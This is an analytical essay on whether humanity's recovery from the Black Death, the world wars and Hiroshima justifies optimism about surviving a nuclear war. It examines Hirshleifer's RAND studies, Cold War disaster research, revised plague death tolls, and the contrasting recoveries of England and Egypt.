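# Does recovery from the Black Death and other catastrophes justify optimism about nuclear war?

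## What is the argument from past catastrophes, and who has made it?

The argument from past catastrophes is that humanity would survive and recover from a nuclear war because it has survived and recovered from earlier disasters. Writers who use it usually point to the Black Death, other pandemics and the two world wars. It developed in the United States in the 1950s, when economists and sociologists with military sponsors tried to predict what would happen to the country after an attack with atomic and then hydrogen bombs. It has since spread to magazine essays and popular debate.

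The Black Death is the most important case in the argument. This plague pandemic, caused by the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, spread through Europe, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and central Asia between 1347 and 1352. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population. *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World* puts the deaths in Europe and the Mediterranean at up to 50 million.

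### The premises and the five claims

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past catastrophes killed large shares of the population and wrecked much of what people had built.
2. After those catastrophes humanity survived, and the stricken societies held together and recovered.
3. A nuclear war would resemble those catastrophes closely enough for their outcomes to predict its own.
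4. Therefore humanity would survive a nuclear war, and its societies would hold together and recover.

Historians can check the first two premises against the evidence. The third is a judgement about a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. Most people who make the argument leave this premise unstated, and further research on the fourteenth century could not settle it.

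The words "survive" and "recover" also cover several different outcomes. Five claims need separating:

- The species survives: enough people remain alive for humanity to continue, whatever their condition.
- Social order holds: the survivors go on living under common rules and authorities.
- Numbers recover: the population regains its size from before the disaster.
- The economy recovers: output, in total or per person, regains its level from before the disaster.
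- Life is tolerable: the people living afterwards could reasonably accept the lives they have.

Survival of the species is the least demanding of these claims, since the other four require it and it guarantees none of them. If order holds because a government forces people to work, the evidence for order is also evidence that life was hard to bear. Total output may fall while output per person rises, as when a population loses a third of its people but keeps its fields. A writer can therefore prove one claim and conclude another without noticing. This happens often enough that it is worth asking which claim the evidence in each version of the argument bears on.

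### Hirshleifer's papers for RAND

The fullest early version of the argument is in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (Hirshleifer 1955). Jack Hirshleifer was an economist who wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with close ties to the US Air Force. He asked what would happen to American society if an enemy dropped hydrogen bombs on the country's hundred largest cities within a short time. Those cities held 29 per cent of the population in 1950, and the hundred largest metropolitan areas held 51 per cent. Hirshleifer thought popular writers were being lurid when they predicted a war of each against all. He wrote that people's urge to belong to an organised society had withstood every historical disaster, and that even the Black Death, in which fear of contagion was especially destructive of social bonds, "did not splinter society".

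With the word "even," Hirshleifer presented the plague as the hard case, a disaster that should have dissolved society if any could, but did not. His inference to bombing holds only if bombing would damage social bonds no more than the plague did.

He also argued that survivors would follow leaders, so the realistic danger was robber bands. He thought the nearest modern parallel to these was the Russian Civil War, which he read as mostly a contest between rival authorities. He expected police and soldiers outside the cities to keep their organisation and legitimacy. Many refugees would be sick, injured or apathetic, he thought, and the towns that took them in would find it wiser to feed them than fight them. He also pointed out that the bombing of Germany and Japan had not overturned either society. These reasons support only one claim from the list, that social order holds, and only for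 one country.

The order he foresaw was grim. He thought martial law might be necessary. He expected masses of refugees who had lost their homes, property and jobs to live among people who had lost nothing, and he called such changes of status perhaps the most explosive consequence of the bombing. Deeds, share certificates and bank records would burn with the cities. Because bombing would destroy assets but leave debts in place, bankruptcies would spread to areas that had not been bombed. He guessed that the government would accept whatever distribution of wealth the bombs had left, give the refugees only minimal support, and put off questions of justice until the emergency was over. Even if his whole forecast is right, life under these conditions might not be tolerable.

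Hirshleifer limited his conclusion to damage below or near the level he had assumed. In a footnote, he observed that an enemy might soon be able to deliver thousands of such bombs. Without radical preparations, he thought, so few people would survive an attack on that scale that "analysis of the post-bombing era may be of little interest". He offered his conclusion tentatively and allowed that it might be "merely a failure of imagination". He added that an analyst using his method might have ruled out the victories of Nazism and Bolshevism in advance.

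He then studied major disasters and recoveries of modern times more systematically in RAND's *Disaster and Recovery: A Historical Survey*, which he completed in April 1963. Two of his main cases, as the Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* recounts, were Russia after the Bolsheviks' attempt to run an economy without markets and Germany after 1945. Both economies revived quickly once governments allowed ordinary buying and selling again. In a passage that DBx (2021) reprints in *Quotation of the Day*, he blamed threats to property and the disruption of monetary exchange for breakdowns in societies that had suffered no visible destruction of resources. That finding is less comforting when read beside his 1955 paper, in which he expected hydrogen bombs to cause the same problems by burning titles, making cheques uncollectable and ruining insurers. A nuclear attack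 would therefore destroy resources and also set off the kind of breakdown he had found in societies whose resources were intact.

Two years later, in *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) turned from social order to the economy, comparing the resources that would remain after a nuclear war with the survivors' needs. He expected a period of privation but concluded that the historical record "does not justify pessimism on the issue of ultimate recovery". The abstract does not distinguish total output from output per person, and "ultimate" sets no deadline for recovery.

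Hirshleifer devoted a study to the Black Death the next year, *Disaster and Recovery: The Black Death in Western Europe* (1966). He found that Western Europe recovered rapidly in the decade after the plague, without fundamental disruption of its economic or political systems, but that its economic advance then slowed or reversed for about a century. He left open how much of this setback the plague itself caused, since wars, possible changes of climate and repeated outbreaks of the disease were also at work. He was blunter about nuclear war than most people who have since cited the plague, writing in the summary that direct inferences "as to possible consequences of nuclear wars can hardly be drawn" from the fourteenth century. He concluded only that the record does not support the view that social collapse or an economic downward spiral is "a necessary consequence of massive disaster".

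Hirshleifer kept to that position when he reprinted the 1963 survey in a 1987 book. In a passage that the Fraser Institute chapter uses as its epigraph, he praised the "extraordinary resiliency" of human populations and social structures, but said it was impossible to prove that breakdown would never follow a disaster, "especially when we contemplate the unprecedented catastrophe of nuclear war". His later encyclopedia article for Econlib quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill on "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation", but adds that recovery is "by no means universal", citing ancient Crete, the Maya and the centuries after the fall of Rome.

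### Why Cold War researchers reached for the plague

Many others reasoned as Hirshleifer did. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi describes a group of American researchers who spent the 1950s studying floods, explosions and tornadoes to learn how people would behave in an atomic war. In *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, she calls their founding assumption the Grand Analogy.

On her account, the Army first turned to studying disasters out of necessity. In October 1948 a poisonous smog killed twenty people and sickened more than 7,000 in Donora, Pennsylvania, and doctors in the US Army's Chemical Corps saw a chance to learn how civilians react to gas. They could not experiment on people, and animal experiments would not show how people panic. No American city had been bombed as British and Japanese cities had been. Colonel John Wood, who headed the Corps' medical division, concluded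 that the only way to learn how Americans would behave was to study disasters as they occurred. He wanted results within a year.

Researchers at the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago held that natural, industrial and wartime disasters share "constant elements", so a scientist who isolated these in peacetime could apply them to war. The range of cases then grew so wide that a literature survey by the anthropologist Anthony Wallace, published in 1956 for the National Academy of Sciences, listed the Black Death together with mine cave-ins, prison camps, hurricanes and labour strikes. By that time, Ghamari-Tabrizi writes, the researchers had stopped defending the assumption that disasters share constant elements.

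The researchers themselves had doubts. Shirley Star, who led the Chicago team, conceded in 1950 that no disaster her colleagues studied would be like the one they would meet in war, but hoped that a dozen or two cases would together reveal what was general. Harry Williams, who ran the National Academy's programme, described thermonuclear war in 1958 as "something new in the history of the United States and of mankind". The novelist Philip Wylie went further, objecting in 1956 that nobody could learn about a nationwide atomic attack from fires, floods and epidemics. Three of the researchers replied that somebody had to think about civil defence, and that collecting data systematically was the best way to do it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not support the third premise, because an analogy's usefulness to planners is no evidence that peacetime disasters resemble nuclear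 war.

The sociologist Charles Fritz made the boldest statement from this group at a 1960 symposium on fallout shelters. Drawing on 140 field studies of disasters, he declared that man "has survived every conceivable form of danger and horror in the past" and would go on doing so "short of total annihilation". That qualification makes his forecast of survival nearly empty, since the dispute is about whether a nuclear war would fall short of total annihilation.

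The historian William Langer of Harvard, by contrast, drew warnings from the plague. In *The Next Assignment*, Langer (1958) urged historians to study the lasting psychological effects of great disasters. His example was the Black Death, which he thought probably the worst single disaster in European history and only the start of some three hundred years of epidemics. In 1963 he told Physicians for Social Responsibility, a medical group concerned with nuclear war, that a society under that threat could learn from the plague. According to The Harvard Crimson, he described how town officials and upper clergy fled, parents deserted their children, and crowds stoned doctors who could not stop the disease. Some survivors turned to flagellation and magic, and others to drink. He also counted the plague among the causes of an economic stagnation that lasted until 1500.

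Langer also held that a nuclear attack "far exceeds the worst epidemics" in its deaths, its suddenness and its destruction, and that survivors would regard it as "man willed and man-made". He defended none of the five claims. He took the plague as a lower bound on the damage, reasoning that if an epidemic did this to the conduct of leaders and neighbours, a nuclear war would do at least as much. In 1955 Hirshleifer had treated the same plague as a disaster that society had already survived. Both reasoned from the plague to nuclear war, but they disagreed about which was worse.

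### Two recent versions

The observation that government carried on through the plague has also appeared outside the debate about nuclear war. In *One-third of Europe dead of the plague*, a newspaper review of a history of the epidemic, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1969) thought the most surprising feature of the plague was how little it altered the larger institutions of the time. He noted that most communities survived, government rarely broke down, and officials went on collecting inheritance taxes. He drew no conclusion about nuclear weapons.

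In *Collapse Won't Reset Society*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, Adam Van Buskirk (2022) argues against people who look forward to collapse as a clean slate. He points to institutions and obligations that survived past catastrophes. English law courts kept sitting for most of the plague years. A Berlin tram conductor who started work in 1935 would probably have been back on the job by 1946, paying rent to the same landlord. In 2019 the German government was still paying pensions that Hitler had decreed in 1941 for foreign volunteers in the Waffen SS. Van Buskirk argues that social orders are overturned by organised political movements, as in France after 1789 or China in 1949.

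Van Buskirk grants that a large nuclear exchange has no precedent, but he estimates its size to compare it with past catastrophes. He cites US government figures of 13 to 34 million dead in an exchange of 3,000 warheads. Allowing for later deaths from hunger and lack of medical care, he raises the toll to between 10 and 20 per cent of the population, and he assumes damage to infrastructure like Germany's in 1945. On those figures, he argues, the shock "could likely fall within the range historically absorbed by modern economies and governments". He expects Americans would be filing tax returns within a year or two. The argument depends heavily on the estimate. It also applies to an exchange of thousands of warheads, the scale that Hirshleifer's footnote had set aside, although the two counts are not directly comparable because the bombs of the mid-1950s had much larger yields than most of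 today's. Later, Van Buskirk drops the estimate and finds it "very difficult to specify any death toll" that would by itself cause lasting changes in systems of government. The death of everyone would do so, and presumably some smaller toll would too.

He argues that social order would hold and that much economic recovery would follow from it. He doesn't claim that this would make life good. He imagines survivors posting on social media while living on thin gruel from a weekly truck, and he thinks the most likely policy is compulsory labour for everyone fit to work, like the English king's order in 1349 that his subjects work at their pre-plague wages.

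A second popular essay, Quartz's *Humanity will outlive climate change and nuclear war*, notes that the 1918 influenza killed 20 to 50 million people, less than 3 per cent of the world's population. It then supposes that the world's militaries fire 10,000 nuclear weapons, one at each of the 10,000 largest urban areas, and that every weapon works and kills everyone in its target area. In this scenario, about 1.6 billion people die. The essay argues that the six billion still alive the next month "could eventually pick up the pieces" because the knowledge behind modern society would survive with them.

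The assumptions about the bombs are deliberately severe; the essayist notes that the share killed in Hiroshima was about 30 per cent. But the calculation counts only deaths from blast and radiation in the target cities, and leaves out later deaths from hunger, cold or disease. Even taken at face value, it bears on only one of the five claims. A toll of 1.6 billion out of 7.6 billion is about a fifth of humanity, a smaller share than the Black Death killed in Europe, and six billion survivors of the first month would make extinction look unlikely. The essay offers no comparable evidence that the survivors would rebuild, only the remark about knowledge. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Luisa Rodriguez have examined whether knowledge would be enough after much larger losses.

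### From "not inevitable" to "likely"

Hirshleifer concluded in 1966 that massive disaster does not necessarily bring collapse. A single society that recovered is enough to establish this. If nine of ten societies collapsed after disasters on the scale of the Black Death and one recovered, his conclusion would still hold, but recovery would be unlikely. To show that recovery is likely, a writer needs to know how often societies recovered and have some reason to think that a nuclear war is comparable to those disasters.

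Hirshleifer's 1965 statement that the record does not justify pessimism can mean either that the evidence favours recovery or only that it fails to show collapse. On the second reading, it supports optimism no more than pessimism. His remark a year later that one can hardly draw direct inferences about nuclear war fits that reading better. Throughout, he was arguing against confident predictions of savagery, and the historical cases do refute the claim that savagery always follows catastrophe. Forecasting recovery takes more than refuting that claim, and in 1966 he declined to make such a forecast from the plague.

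Hirshleifer's admirers have been less careful than he was. An Econlib (2020) post on the 1987 passage stresses how careful a scholar he was and objects only to the word "extraordinary", on the grounds that such resilience "happens virtually every time there's a disaster". This turns a finding about what need not happen into a claim about what almost always happens, although Hirshleifer's own article for the same site lists societies that never recovered. Van Buskirk's phrase "could likely" also runs together possibility and probability. The Quartz essay begins with what six billion people "could" do and ends with the claim that we "can't nuke ourselves back to the Stone Age".

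Between 1963 and 1973 the American civil defence agency spent more than $17 million on contract research into recovery from nuclear attack. Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) reviewed the results for the Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* and interviewed more than forty specialists. They reported that years of research had found no "single factor that would preclude recovery", but also that there was no way to prove the nation could survive and recover. Even if each factor is survivable alone, several may not be survivable together. They named human behaviour, social and political disorganisation, and restarting the economy as the major unanswered questions. Yet they left human behaviour and political disorganisation off their list of obstacles to recovery because they considered the evidence unconvincing.

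## What did the Black Death do, and how long did recovery take?

In the past few years, historians have reopened the question of how many people the Black Death killed. People who argue from past catastrophes usually take it as settled that the plague killed a third to a half of the people wherever it went, and that the survivors recovered. Historians know most about recovery in England, because its records are unusually full, but England's experience is a poor guide to Egypt's or Poland's.

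### The death toll

Most estimates of the Black Death's toll in Europe fall between 30 and 60 per cent of the population. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a survey of the economic research, supports a figure of 40 per cent with a population-weighted average of 274 places. Its regional figures range from 20–35 per cent in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal to about 50 per cent in Italy and 55 per cent in England. Even nearby towns could differ widely, with Trento losing about 80 per cent of its people and Verona 45 per cent. A town's size, density and trade connections barely predicted its losses.

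Historians' estimates of the death toll vary even for England. The legal historian Robert Palmer worked with a toll of one third in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381* (2001), while Mark Bailey puts it at around half in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (2024).

Historians build these figures from tax lists, parish records, wills, court documents, chronicles and tombstones. Records good enough for statistics survive only for parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, so historians have filled the gaps by assuming that undocumented regions suffered about as badly as documented ones. The highest totals depend on that assumption. Ole Benedictow, whose history of the plague is the usual source for them, estimates that around 50 million people died in Europe, half the population or more.

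*Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption with pollen, which collects in lake beds and bogs in layers that scientists can date. Medieval grain farming needed many workers, so if half a region's people died, cereal pollen should fall, and pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned fields should rise. The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 countries and compared the century before the plague with the century after.

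Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, forest also grew back. But in Ireland, much of central and eastern Europe and parts of Iberia, farming held steady or grew. Labour-intensive farming expanded in Poland, the Baltic countries and central Spain, according to Gavi's *Black Death was not as widespread or catastrophic as long thought*, an account of the study for general readers.

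The pollen is strong evidence against a uniform death toll of one half, but weaker evidence about any single region. It records changes in land use, and Izdebski and colleagues know of no way to convert these into population figures. If settlers moved in after an epidemic, the pollen record would hide the deaths, and Poles were colonising new land throughout the century. Samples at an average site are 58 years apart. Central and northern England and the Low Countries, where the written evidence is good, have too few pollen sites for the method to work. The pollen and written evidence also conflict over Spain, which Jedwab and colleagues list among the countries with high mortality. If the pollen is a fair guide, Europe's overall death rate was well below Benedictow's estimate, and possibly below 40 per cent.

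Nobody has reliable estimates by country for the Middle East. Stuart Borsch's *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (2014) describes how officials in Cairo counted the dead in later outbreaks. One department registered deaths by name to handle inheritances, but it missed the poor, who left nothing, and so recorded perhaps a third of the total. Other officials counted bodies at the open prayer sites where mourners brought them before burial. Only scattered totals survive for towns and villages outside Cairo, and Borsch estimates the rest by scaling down the Cairo figures. Michael Dols had earlier estimated that a third of Egyptians died. Borsch thinks losses in provincial towns and villages were substantially higher, and he considers realistic an estimate that rural Egypt lost more than 40 per cent of its people between 1347 and 1517, which includes deaths from later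 outbreaks.

### The later outbreaks

The plague returned to England in 1361–62 and killed roughly 15 per cent of the population. Chroniclers called this outbreak the Children's Plague. The historian Mark Ormrod, in *Black Death*, explains that many adults had some immunity from the first epidemic, so the disease fell hardest on the generation born since. It therefore killed many of the people who would have restored the population. The plague came back in 1369, 1375 and the early 1390s, less deadly and less widespread each time.

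Egypt fared worse, with some twenty-eight outbreaks between 1349 and 1517 by Dols's count, or about one every five or six years. The outbreak of 1430 killed about 90,000 people in Cairo in four and a half months, and the one in 1460 killed some 70,000. The pandemic that began with the Black Death lasted until the early eighteenth century in Europe, and plague recurred in Egypt until 1894. In most places the next epidemic arrived before the survivors had made up the losses from the last, so recovery from the Black Death has no clear starting date.

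### Courts and government

English government was working again within about two years, and in some respects it never stopped. *They are all dead except a few*, a comparison of the plague years with the COVID-19 pandemic, recounts that Edward III closed the courts during the epidemic, restricted travel and ordered London and other large towns to clean their streets. He also postponed the Parliament due to meet at Westminster in January 1349. But in June of that year, while plague was still widespread in much of the country, his council issued a sweeping new labour law. Parliament met in February 1351 and strengthened it, and a new class of royal justices was soon sitting four times a year in every county. The war with France, which had lapsed into a truce, had fully resumed by 1355.

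Local courts kept going too, under strain. The Digital Humanities Institute at the University of Sheffield describes a manor court roll from 1349–50, much of which concerns personal quarrels and violence. The lord made 15 shillings and 8 pence that year from unclaimed stray animals. Yet couples were marrying, and tenancies were changing hands in the usual legal form.

Closing the courts later became an ordinary precaution. According to History of Parliament's *Plague, prorogation and the suspension of the courts in fifteenth-century England* (2020), plague closed the English courts for all or part of at least ten law terms in the fifteenth century, including two in a row in 1479. A government that can shut its courts for a term and reopen them is robust, and on this point the English evidence supports those who say social order holds.

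Palmer argues that the king's ministers tried to preserve traditional society by punitive legal means, but transformed it in the process because government began to intervene in matters it had previously left alone, chiefly wages.

### Wages and the Ordinance of Labourers

The plague made most workers poorer at first, though it is famous for making them better off, since the survivors had more land and more bargaining power per head. Crops went unharvested, building stopped and prices rose sharply. Consumer prices in England rose 27 per cent between 1348 and 1350, and Jedwab and colleagues report that real wages (what a day's pay would buy) fell by about 20 per cent over the same two years. In Spain they were 9 per cent lower by 1350. In the city of Florence, by contrast, the real wages of unskilled workers rose 87 per cent in two years, but the authorities held down pay in the surrounding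 countryside, where labourers had to buy food at inflated prices.

The English law of June 1349 was the Ordinance of Labourers, which Parliament expanded in 1351 as the Statute of Labourers. It capped wages at the rates of 1347 and earlier. Able-bodied people under sixty who had no trade and too little land to support themselves had to work for whoever required them. Workers had to accept long contracts, usually for a year, instead of day wages, and could not leave their home district for better pay if there was work for them there. The Ordinance blamed the labour shortage partly on workers who were "rather willing to beg in idleness". Fines went towards the taxes that each community owed the king, which gave neighbours a reason to report one another.

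Two recent studies have challenged the general view among historians that the Ordinance extended controls local courts had long applied, and that employers of every kind united behind it. Bailey searched the records of manorial and borough courts and found very few public prosecutions under the law, which suggests that local juries had little interest in enforcing it. The law had some success in the early 1350s, while the tax incentive lasted. It failed because it tried to reverse the largest recorded shock to the supply of labour, in a labour market that was already large and mostly unregulated, and because the crown had few officials and relied on unpaid local men to bring cases. By the early 1370s money wages were more than 50% higher than in the early 1340s. The daily pay of a thatcher and his mate together had risen from 3.5 pence to 5.7.

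Employers could still use the law against individual workers. Nicholas Amor's *Labour Litigation in the Court of Common Pleas in the Fourteenth Century* (2025) counts the labour suits that private employers brought in one of the main royal courts, sampling one law term every five years. There were 61 in 1355, 203 in 1360, 303 in 1380 and still 153 in 1400. Nearly all concerned workers who had left before their contracts ended. In 1360 a village constable in Berkshire arrested Isabel Ledecombe and returned her to her master. Another worker said he had been apprenticed to a weaver before he was ten and had left after three months because the weaver used him as a cleaner and denied him food and drink. From 1361 the penalty for leaving early was prison or the stocks, without bail, and the juries came largely from the employing class.

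The two findings are compatible. Employers could hold down the general level of wages for no more than a few years, but for half a century they could take individual workers to court. An assessment of whether workers' lives improved has to include both.

English real wages rose for about a century after the plague, until the middle of the fifteenth century, and then fell as the population began to grow again. Historians disagree about how much the higher wages improved people's lives. Official holidays multiplied, and by one estimate the working year shrank from 264 days before the plague to between 200 and 210 after it. Some economists think workers chose more leisure because they could now afford it. The historian John Hatcher argues that few farm labourers could have found 250 days' work a year at the high rates in the records, so their yearly earnings rose less than their daily pay.

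Other gains were clearer. About two million English people were serfs in 1300, bound to a lord and owing him labour or payments. By 1400 there were about one million, and by 1500 only a few thousand. Jedwab and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to serfs leaving bad manors for better ones. Wealth also became less concentrated. In the parts of Italy with good records, the richest tenth of households held 65 to 70 per cent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about half by 1450, though inequality rose again in the sixteenth century.

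### Population

Population recovered far more slowly than government did. Bailey puts England's population at about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s and 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. Ormrod finds virtually no growth for a century after the Black Death, and Amor describes the population as depressed for nearly two centuries. In many other parts of Europe, too, the population kept falling until about 1450.

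The record of city populations appears more encouraging. Koyama, Jedwab and Johnson, in *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*, combined death rates with population estimates for 165 European cities and found that cities on average regained their former size within two centuries. In 1400, however, a city that had lost 10 per cent of its people in the plague was still 8.7 per cent smaller because of it. Recovery also varied between cities. Hamburg and Liège grew rapidly, while Winchester, which had 5,000 to 8,000 people before the plague, had 3,000 in 1377 and did not recover.

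Cities also recovered by drawing in people from the countryside, since more townspeople usually died than were born. Several towns offered newcomers citizenship and tax exemptions. Orvieto, in central Italy, excused them from taxes and military service for ten years. The villages that supplied the migrants shrank, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, most of them gradually as people left. A city's recovery is therefore weak evidence that its region recovered. Population figures for medieval cities are also shaky. Jedwab and colleagues write in one passage of their survey that Florence regained its population in thirty years, and in another that it did not do so for "many centuries".

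### Total output

England's population fell from 5.5 million to 2.5 million, so each person would have had to produce 2.2 times as much to keep total output level. Output per head did rise, but Jedwab and colleagues report that it rose more slowly than wages. They also calculate that, for the loss of 40 per cent of a population to raise income per head by half, land and other natural resources would have to account for about three-quarters of the economy. Even on that generous assumption, total output would fall by a tenth, because the remaining 60 per cent of people would each produce only one and a half times as much.

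Hirshleifer's account of a quick revival followed by a slow century broadly holds for Western Europe, if "revival" means that markets and governments were working again. England's wool trade declined and trading became more costly. Farmers gave up poor land, and landlords who could not find ploughmen turned fields over to sheep. In Spain, output per head was lower after the plague than before it, so total output must have fallen by a larger share than the population. Economists usually attribute this to Spain's already sparse population, which meant that losing people hurt its markets more than the extra land per person helped the survivors.

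### Egypt and eastern Europe

Egypt had a large, productive farm economy before the plague. It lost people on a scale comparable to England's, and its economy declined for well over a century. Borsch traces the decline to problems with irrigation.

Medieval Egyptians farmed with the Nile's yearly flood. In early autumn, canals carried the floodwater into enormous basins walled by earth dikes, which held it on the land for forty to fifty days while it soaked in and left its silt. Farmers then drained the basins and sowed the winter crop. The flood clogged the canals, and farmers had to cut the dikes to let the water through, so every spring labourers dredged the canals and rebuilt the dikes. Fifteenth-century writers put the workforce at 120,000 for the large canals and dikes alone, and Borsch finds that nineteenth-century records give similar numbers.

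Repeated plague took those workers away. Silted canals no longer filled the basins, and broken dikes let the water run off too soon. A flood of 17 to 18 cubits on the gauge at Cairo had once been about right, and anything over 18 threatened to drown the fields. The official al-Qalqashandī wrote in the early fifteenth century that floods of 19 and even 20 cubits now failed to water the land. In some years floods wrecked villages in one district and left fields dry in another. When a main dike gave way, a series of local dikes could fail with it, and each failure made the next repair more expensive.

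Borsch's estimates of farm output give the result, relative to the land survey of 1315:

| Year | Farm output (1315 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1315 | 1.00 |
| 1400 | 0.50 |
| 1410 | 0.45 |
| 1517 | 0.42 |
| 1528 | 0.36 |
| 1597 | 0.45 |

The figures come from different sources, and Borsch extrapolated the one for 1400 from treasury receipts, so small changes are unreliable. But a fall of about half that lasted through the sixteenth century is too large to be explained by problems with the sources. Real wages in Cairo also fell after the plague, so Egyptian labourers who survived got none of the gains that English labourers did.

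The plague did not damage the canals themselves, and rulers and landlords might have kept the irrigation system going with fewer people if they had concentrated labour on the most important works and paid for it. Borsch thinks the military elite who held the land made matters worse by raising rents, forcing peasants to work without wages and diverting irrigation taxes to themselves. Borsch's *The Black Death in Egypt and England* goes further and argues that landholding was the main reason England recovered and Egypt did not. English landlords mostly lived on their estates and felt the loss of each tenant, while Egyptian landlords lived in the cities and held their land from a central state. The 2014 article gives more weight to geography. Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence does not clearly show which mattered more, because the irrigation system that needed the most labour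 also had the most predatory management. On either explanation, a country's recovery depended on whether the survivors could maintain the infrastructure they inherited.

Eastern Europe is the other standard contrast. After 1500, while serfdom was disappearing in the west, landlords in the east imposed it for the first time or tightened it, and it lasted until the nineteenth century. Economists have suggested that eastern Europe had few towns for runaway serfs to escape to, that its rulers depended on nobles for soldiers and let them treat the peasants as they wished, and that western demand for Baltic and Polish grain made forced labour more profitable.

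Pollen evidence complicates the usual view that the Black Death freed peasants in western Europe and led to serfdom in the east, depending on who held power. If Poland lost few people, its landlords did not face the same shortage of workers as England's, and the plague would have contributed to eastern serfdom only indirectly, through western demand for grain. The gap of a century and a half between the plague and eastern serfdom also suggests an indirect link. Egypt is a stronger example of a country that suffered as badly as England and did not recover.

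### The massacres of Jews

Christians in many towns blamed Jews for spreading the disease. Jedwab and colleagues call the violence that followed the worst persecution of Jews in medieval Europe. At least 363 European towns had Jewish communities on the eve of the plague. During the plague, townspeople or the authorities killed or drove out about half of these communities, and some used the chaos to seize Jewish property.

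Among 124 towns for which both the death rate and the presence of a Jewish community are known, those that lost more of their people were less likely to attack their Jews, so panic in the worst-hit towns does not explain where the violence happened. The three economists think badly hit towns had more need of their Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders. This pattern was stronger where Jews lent money, and it vanished where other lenders worked nearby. It was weaker near places where people had earlier accused Jews of murdering Christian children, and in towns that the plague first reached around Christmas or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus.

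Who governed also affected how severe the violence against Jews was. Finley and Koyama studied 340 Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of German and neighbouring states under an elected emperor. They found that violence was more severe in free cities and in towns under bishops than in the lands of the emperor or the great secular princes, and they conclude that Jews were most at risk where no single ruler had a strong interest in protecting them. This is one more reason to separate social order from safety. Town councils and bishops' courts kept working in places where the Jewish community no longer existed, and a city that regained its numbers with Christian migrants could appear to have recovered in any table of populations.

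The pogroms had lasting effects. Towns that had attacked their Jews grew about 30 per cent more slowly in each later century than towns that had protected them. Voigtländer and Voth found that places that had pogroms during the plague also gave the Nazi party more votes in the 1920s and later deported more Jews to concentration camps. Later plagues in Europe did not set off pogroms of this kind.

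### What the plague alone can establish

England lost about half its people in two years and kept its king, courts and Parliament, which supports the claim that social order can hold. The plague does not similarly support the idea of a quick recovery in population or total output, since neither recovered within the lifetimes of English adults who survived 1349 or of their grandchildren.

Whether the survivors were better off depended on where they lived and who they were. The case for optimism usually rests on English labourers around 1450, but the experience of Egyptian peasants, or of Jewish families in German towns, supports the opposite conclusion.

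The newer mortality evidence, which suggests a lower death toll, weakens the comparison with nuclear war. If Poland, the Baltic and much of Spain lost few people, their growth in the following century isn't evidence of how a society copes with losing half its population. Europe as a whole would also have recovered with large regions nearly intact, and these could have sent grain and other goods to the regions the plague had emptied.

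## How did societies fare after other wars, famines and conquests?

Germany and Japan also recovered from the Second World War with help from undamaged places. Optimists cite these recoveries more often than any except Western Europe's. Other societies took centuries to regain what they had lost, and some never did.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Hirshleifer writes on Econlib that Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years of their defeat, and within twenty had overtaken some of the victors in important respects. He also describes how quickly Hamburg restarted after air raids in July and August 1943 destroyed about half its buildings and killed 40,000 people, fewer than 3 per cent of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again within days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day, but tank trucks had to deliver water.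 Within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its former productivity, though about 500,000 of its people had moved permanently to other parts of Germany.

Air raids in the Second World War destroyed a much larger share of buildings and machines than of people. American bombing destroyed two-thirds of productive capacity in the 66 Japanese cities it targeted and killed about 300,000 of Japan's roughly 70 million people. The Black Death killed people but left land and tools intact, so each survivor had more of both. German and Japanese survivors still had the numbers and skills to replace what the bombs had destroyed.

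Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that the West German economy remained severely dislocated until the cities had rebuilt their housing. Urban factories could not find enough workers, so machines that had survived the war stood idle, while rural areas gained workers and grew more easily.

Hirshleifer also explains how both countries could have done much worse. War makes food scarce, and governments often respond by capping its price to keep city people calm. Farmers then deliver less. City people turn to black markets and barter, or travel to the countryside to look for food, all of which wastes time and goods. Many leave the city, and industry loses its workers. If the government then seizes crops by force, farmers may stop growing them. Most of this happened in Russia after 1917. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people in three years, and industrial output fell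 to a fifth of its pre-war level. In Germany and Japan, reforms restored market prices before the decline went nearly that far.

### Hiroshima and the other bombed cities

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities to have suffered a nuclear attack, and Hiroshima's recovery is the optimists' most striking example. The bomb killed about a third of the city's 320,000 people and injured another third, according to *Experiences and Extrapolations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Harwell, 1985), a chapter of a report on nuclear war by the international scientific committee SCOPE. Hiroshima regained its 1945 population within about a decade. By the time of the report it had some 900,000 people, although many survivors were still living with the bomb's long-term effects.

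Hiroshima recovered with outside help. The authorities had prepared medical squads for air raids, but 270 of the 298 mobilised doctors became casualties. That evening, surviving officials asked the national government and neighbouring prefectures for doctors, food and medicine. Outside doctors began arriving the next day, and by early October more than 3,000 medical workers had reached the city. About 150,000 people fled to nearby towns and villages, where schools and private homes took in thousands of the injured. The war ended nine days after the bombing, so no further attack interrupted the work. Harwell judges that outside help was also essential to the city's long-term recovery, and that survivors of a large nuclear war could not expect it.

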